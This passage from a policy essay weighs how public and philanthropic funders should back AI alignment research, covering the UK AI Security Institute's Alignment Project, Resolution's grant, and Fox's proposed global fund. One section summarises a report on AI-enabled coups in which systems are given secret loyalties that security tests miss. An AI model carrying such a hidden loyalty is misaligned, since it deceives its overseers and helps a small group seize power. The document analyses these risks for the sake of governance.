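The level at which this happens depends on how hostile the two states are. Bitter enemies are more willing to use dangerous versions anyway, so safety research does less to encourage recklessness and starts reducing risk sooner. Likewise, in the invented example, a developer reckless enough to deploy at a 20% risk would impose an expected loss of $950 billion on society, and cutting the risk to 5% would reduce that loss by $750 billion. So alignment research can backfire in this way only if the developer would otherwise have withheld some deployment.

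If a company already builds and releases the most capable systems it can, it has less room to take more risk when safeguards improve. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a related model, says that safety research might still lead such companies to push the limits of performance further, but that this effect would probably be smaller.

### Solving only the visible problems

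Wei Dai (2025) makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and policymakers can easily understand some safety problems, and will probably not deploy an AI system until these seem to be solved. Other problems are hard to understand, and leaders may deploy a system without solving them. Solving the easily understood problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the others. Wei Dai concludes that work on the most easily understood problems may do more harm than good, and that making an obscure problem easy to understand is almost as good as solving it.

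Suppose that, in the invented example, 16 percentage points of the 20% risk come from a problem everyone can see and 4 points come from one that nobody in charge understands. The developer holds the system back because of the visible problem. When researchers solve it, the system looks completely safe and the developer releases it, at an expected cost to society of $150 billion. A licensing requirement would not prevent the release, because the regulator would see no risk either.

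Some commenters on Wei Dai's post doubted that leaders would hold systems back over visible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If leaders deploy systems regardless, solving the visible problems does little to speed up deployment and removes a danger. Another commenter distrusted any argument that something shouldn't be improved because people will react badly. Wei Dai replied that supporters of capabilities research could use the same reasoning.

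Solving visible problems may also help people solve hidden ones. According to Wei Dai, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks that aligning current models builds knowledge and skills that people will need to align much more capable ones. This seems to be the best reply for a funder, but it only justifies work that teaches something about the harder problem. Otherwise the money might be better spent on finding and explaining problems that decision-makers have missed.

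### More governance and more alignment research

None of this is a good reason to stop alignment research. A developer who stopped at 20% in the example would avoid a catastrophe but give up all the benefits, and a more reckless rival might build and release a similar system. Society gains only if researchers get the risk below 1%, and they will probably have to pass through every level in between to get there. The danger comes from releasing the system during that time, which licensing could prevent while the research continues. Guest and colleagues are confident that measures like this can make support for alignment very beneficial overall.

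Funders could still do harm by paying for research that makes a system only partly safe when nobody has the power to delay its release. They will rarely know how safe a system is, since nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that precisely. But they can ask whether the developer is holding a system back, and whether their project would remove the developer's main reason for waiting.

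Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Better filters should therefore lead fairly directly to a release, so in this case safeguards clearly affect what a company deploys.

We know from the pause that Anthropic is not yet satisfied with its safeguards, but not whether that release would be harmful. Once Anthropic is satisfied, the remaining risk could be below society's threshold or well above it, and no public estimate of either is good enough to tell us which. Improving the filters would also do little about accidents, because they are meant to stop misuse.

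A company also doesn't have to set its threshold purely by profit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that good practices spread because rivals want to attract the same recruits. Caution may even please investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but if caution is good for business, the valley will be narrower.

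Guest and colleagues note that a valley can also occur before training, if a model could do harm before its release. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that this was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. A regulator who only looked at finished models would have no say in such a decision.

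### The bad principal problem

Harm can come from developers who accept too much risk, but alignment can also help someone who wants to do harm. An AI system's principal is the person or organisation whose intentions it is aligned with. If the principal has bad aims, better alignment makes the system better at carrying them out. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, and their main example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance or to entrench its power.

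Alignment makes a system more useful to such a government and less likely to cause an accident that would hurt the government itself. Even a dictator might hesitate to put an unreliable system in charge of the police.

A commercial chatbot's principal is the company, which presumably wants it to refuse users' harmful requests. Alignment research can therefore both reduce misuse by a company's customers and increase the harm that a malicious developer could do.

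Guest and colleagues suggest keeping powerful systems away from people with bad aims by refusing licences to developers who are likely to be malicious and controlling access to large computing clusters. They think it is more important to protect the weights of existing models, through better security and perhaps limits on publishing them, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. If these measures fail, governments can punish misuse and make society harder to attack, for example by fixing software flaws.

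Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made the first two measures less effective. By late 2026 the best of these models, mostly from Chinese companies, were only some months behind the best closed ones. A malicious group can now download a capable model instead of training one on a huge cluster, although it still needs a lot of computing power to run many copies. Better security at one company doesn't restrict access to a model that another company has released. A government can restrict future releases by developers in its own country, but it cannot recall old weights or stop releases abroad without an international agreement.

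If open models remain some months behind, these measures can still give society time to prepare for each new dangerous ability before almost anyone can use it. This makes the last suggestion, defending society against misuse, more important than it was in 2023. But open models also have benefits, including for safety research, and they make it harder for one government or company to control the technology.

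### Can we trust governments?

Guest and colleagues know that some governments are bad principals. But they count governments among the institutions that try to act in the public interest, and several of their remedies would give governments more control over who can build AI. A government that starts with good intentions, or a few of its officials, could later abuse that control.

In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and these people may refuse. Leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. The head of an AI project could also give its systems a secret loyalty that security tests don't detect, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems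 for themselves.

Better alignment would make the first of these more dangerous, because a leader needs a system that reliably obeys. Limiting the number of developers could make the last one easier. The three authors recommend rules against such misuse, checks for secret loyalties, and wider access to the most advanced systems. The argument is mostly about AI more capable than today's, so it gives funders little idea of how likely a coup is, but it does show that keeping AI away from outsiders is not enough.

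In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) questions whether a system has a single principal. Users, regulators and people affected by a system may want different things from it, and a system that works well and transparently for one group can still harm another. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that suffer most from biased arrest data have the least power to correct the system. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and wants institutions that let affected people challenge the answer.

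Under LaCroix's definition, an obedient surveillance system is misaligned with the citizens it watches, whereas Guest and colleagues would call it well aligned with a bad principal. Both would agree about the harm, but LaCroix's definition makes it harder for a funder to treat success for the developer as success for everyone. Some alignment research can help, such as methods for detecting hidden loyalties in a model. Those methods will protect the public only if someone independent of the government and the developer can use them.

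## How should a funder choose projects, and what have public funders done since?

The four problems affect some projects much more than others, so Guest and colleagues end with a procedure for judging projects one at a time. A funder should ask:

- How far would the project reduce accident and misuse risks?
- How far could it increase them, through one of the four problems or in some other way?
- Could the funder or the researchers do anything to limit the increase?

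Few funders can answer these questions alone. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders ask AI safety experts for advice, or have them look for flaws in the funders' plans. A funder can also publish its approach so that anyone can criticise it. Critics should also test applicants' explanations of how their projects would reduce risk.

### What the procedure leaves open

Guest and colleagues don't say how much to spend, how to turn the answers into a score, or what to do when experts disagree. Disagreement is likely, since some of the report's reviewers objected to its examples of good projects.

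Suppose one expert thinks a project would reduce risk by 5 units, and an equally credible expert thinks it would increase risk by 3. The average is a reduction of 1 unit, so a funder who goes by averages would pay for the project. But if a small study could show who was right, the funder could run it first and pay for the full project only if the first expert was right. That would reduce risk by an expected 2.5 units, minus the cost of the study. This won't work for every disagreement, because a small study can show whether a method works but not how quickly companies would use it to build more powerful systems.

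The procedure also ends when the funder makes its choice, but side effects may only become clear once the work has started. Applicants can try several funders, and if ten funders judge a risky project separately, the most optimistic one may pay for it. Funders could make this less likely by telling each other why they turned a project down.

### The Alignment Project

We can compare this advice with a later fund, the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists backers including two Canadian research bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and for a share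 of up to £5 million in AWS computing credits. Start-ups could seek venture capital in return for equity.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. By then OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined the fund, which had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

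In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it wanted projects that would reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Applicants could work on designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, or on stopping systems that do. This fits the advice to put risk reduction first. Control research also aims to stop systems that are already trying to do harm, and IAPS found no papers on it by the leading companies in its count.

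### Did applicants have to rule out capabilities work?

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) published criteria for the Alignment Project did not cover the chance that a project would mainly advance AI capabilities. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* said AISI would assess whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver it. An application had to pass on all five counts, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Applicants did have to consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but as part of showing that their research was feasible, so AISI probably meant risks to the project and not to the public.

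To show that a proposal was actionable, applicants had to consider how it met the needs of industry or regulators. This criterion could even favour work that companies would do anyway, since industry will often pay for the research it needs.

Reviewers may still have asked about capabilities. AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their "theory of change", their account of how the research would lead to the intended result. This account is close to the explanation Guest and colleagues recommend. A separate panel then judged the full proposals, because staff who had worked on a proposal might favour it. AISI also published its priorities and criteria, so outsiders could criticise them.

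AISI had much less time to scrutinise projects before the shortlist. Applicants had 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, and the timetable gave AISI one week to assess every application, which was too little time to look closely at the side effects of 800 projects. If the application form had included a short question about side effects, reviewers could at least have identified which proposals needed a closer look.

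AISI asked applicants why their organisation needed the money, but this doesn't establish whether the work would happen without it, since a company may be about to do a project that a university can't afford. For its smaller Challenge Fund, launched a few months earlier, AISI had asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AI Security Institute's *Grants*), which is almost exactly the test that the IAPS advice implies.

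### Two of the funded projects

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford received a grant to study a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new optimiser's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance.

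This project could reduce accident risk if researchers can turn better predictions into control, which the team plans to test. It could also increase risk by making powerful models cheaper to train. Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental contributions to capabilities matter much, but faster training is one of the things this team set out to test. AISI could limit the danger by funding the steering experiments first and deciding about the rest after seeing the results. This would be a small change, since AISI already pays researchers monthly, after they report on their progress.

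AISI may well have been right to fund the project. Developers are unlikely to adopt a safer training method that is slow or produces weak models, so the team probably has to do some work on performance.

Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The project falls under safety by design, one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

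Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications, and an advisory role does not mean he had any say in this grant. But the overlap points to a difficulty with relying on outside experts in a small field, where many of the people best able to judge a proposal have applied for money themselves or work with someone who has.

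### Should public money make AI easier to adopt?

The UK government has presented the fund partly as a way to get more people to use AI. When it launched the fund, it said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the argument in February 2026 in the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

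Encouraging AI adoption is a weak reason to spend public money on alignment. AI companies profit when customers trust their products, so they already have reason to pay for research that earns trust. Wider use also exposes more people to harm if a system fails. Ministers could reply that the whole country gains from adoption, while AI companies receive only part of that gain and so spend too little on this research. That may be true, but the same argument applies to many useful technologies.

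Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, gave a better reason at the launch, saying that alignment was under-resourced and progressing too slowly compared with AI development. This is much closer to the IAPS argument. AISI also defined the fund's scope by risk, so the talk of adoption may have had little effect on which projects it funded.

### When AI companies help to pay

OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection process and would only let AISI fund more projects that had already passed review. It also argued that AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of research, and that outsiders can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

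This arrangement makes good economic sense. A shared fund is one way to discourage companies from free-riding on each other's safety research, and the UK gets more research for its money.

Companies could steer the fund away from research that might embarrass them or lead to stricter rules. AISI allowed each coalition member to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined late, but Anthropic and AWS were members from the start. This doesn't mean either used that freedom to protect itself. AISI could settle the question by publishing each funder's criteria and the projects it paid for.

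Researchers own whatever they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free licence that it can pass on to others. If it passed results on to AI companies, they could start using new safety methods sooner, but also any method that happened to speed up training. AISI decides on any limits to publication case by case, so it could restrict the sharing of such findings, as Guest and colleagues suggest.

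### No second round, but more money for testing

In February 2026 the government said that a second round of funding would open that summer. By August the AI Security Institute had written on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and it does not seem to have opened a second round since.

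On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for AISI, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. The announcement does not mention grants to outside researchers, so we shouldn't count the £120 million as a replacement for the second round.

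Testing is still a sensible use of public money, because companies have a motive to make their own tests easy to pass. But tests mostly find faults, and someone else has to work out how to fix them. A researcher with a new alignment method could not have applied to the Alignment Project for funding in 2026.

One possible funder was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another UK public body. Guest and colleagues had named it in 2023, alongside the US National Science Foundation, as an example of a government funder. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed its Safeguarded AI programme as open for funding in September 2026. The programme supports work on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove how a system will behave. It is narrower than the Alignment Project, whose grants also went to economists and cognitive scientists.

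The October package also included £165 million for defences against biological threats and £60 million to improve cyber defences with AI agents. This spending follows another piece of IAPS advice, to make society harder to attack in case other safeguards fail.

### One very large grant

Philanthropists have been spending more and deciding faster. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit set up the month before, announced a $160 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). Irving, the former AISI chief scientist, leads Resolution. The commitment is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, but it goes to a single organisation. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever.

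Resolution plans to partly automate theoretical research on alignment and to run experiments alongside it. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving includes a base grant of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Resolution will pass a small part of the base grant on to other researchers.

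Sixty small grants let a funder try many ideas and lose little if one fails. But small teams can rarely afford much computing power or match the salaries at AI companies. AISI also recommended that the projects it funded directly last four to six months, which is very short for theoretical research. Resolution argues for a large grant on the grounds that companies are building dangerous systems quickly and alignment researchers need similar resources to keep up.

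Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project made its first awards more than five months after applications closed. Speed is valuable if early safety research does the most good, as in Gan's model. But six weeks gives outside experts little time to criticise a $160 million plan, particularly one open to Ngo's objection that automating alignment research may also advance capabilities.

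Resolution says it will do no large training runs, which rules out one way of advancing capabilities. But neither condition on the extra $52 million concerns side effects. Coefficient Giving could have made part of the money depend on an outside review of who can use Resolution's automated research tools.

Philanthropic funding may also come to depend on the success of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of these companies would then rise and fall with their valuations. Donors who own AI shares could also lose money if the research they fund leads to strict regulation. Governments therefore have a good reason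 to keep paying for some of the research, even when philanthropists can pay for more of it.

### The political case for spending on alignment

Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at a Berlin think tank, thinks governments should spend far more on alignment research. Fox (2025) argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that the public was paying too little attention to AI for politicians to risk costly regulation. AI companies were also becoming harder to regulate, because the economy and the armed forces were starting to depend on them. In the meantime, governments could fund research. This is fairly cheap, all parties want to prevent cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and countries without leading AI companies can contribute. If a big effort to solve alignment failed, policymakers would at least learn how hard the problem is.

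Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, and proposed a Global Alignment Fund to which eleven countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes would each contribute 1% of their government's research budget. These countries have a combined GDP of about $60 trillion. If they spend 3% of it on research and development, and governments pay a fifth of that, the fund would receive $3.6 billion, nine times Fox's upper limit for existing spending.

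That estimate is rough and already dated. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone equals 40% of it, although the money may last several years. Regulation also looks less hopeless than it did in early 2025, now that the US Congress has serious licensing bills to consider.

Fox leaves open how the fund would work, and some of the options would fit badly with the IAPS advice. One option, tax credits for alignment research, would let companies claim for work they would have done anyway, such as using human feedback to make chatbots more helpful. Fox also defines alignment research as more or less anything that gives society more control over powerful AI. With a definition that vague, a fund of $3.6 billion a year would need much stricter checks against capabilities work than the Alignment Project's.

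A deeper disagreement is about whether research can come before regulation. Fox recommends spending on alignment when regulation is not politically feasible, but that is also when the dangerous valley is hardest to avoid. A government in that position could start with research that reveals hidden dangers, which may also help persuade the public that regulation is needed.

### Has the IAPS report influenced funders?

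There is little evidence on whether the report influenced public funders. Fox cites Delaney and Guest on the gaps in companies' research, but does not mention "Safeguarding the Safeguards". AISI's Alignment Project does several things the report recommends, but its application guidance does not cite the report. Research funders commonly use expert reviewers and publish their criteria, so AISI could easily have done both without reading it. The published criteria do not include whether a project might advance capabilities, which would have been a more distinctive sign of the report's influence.
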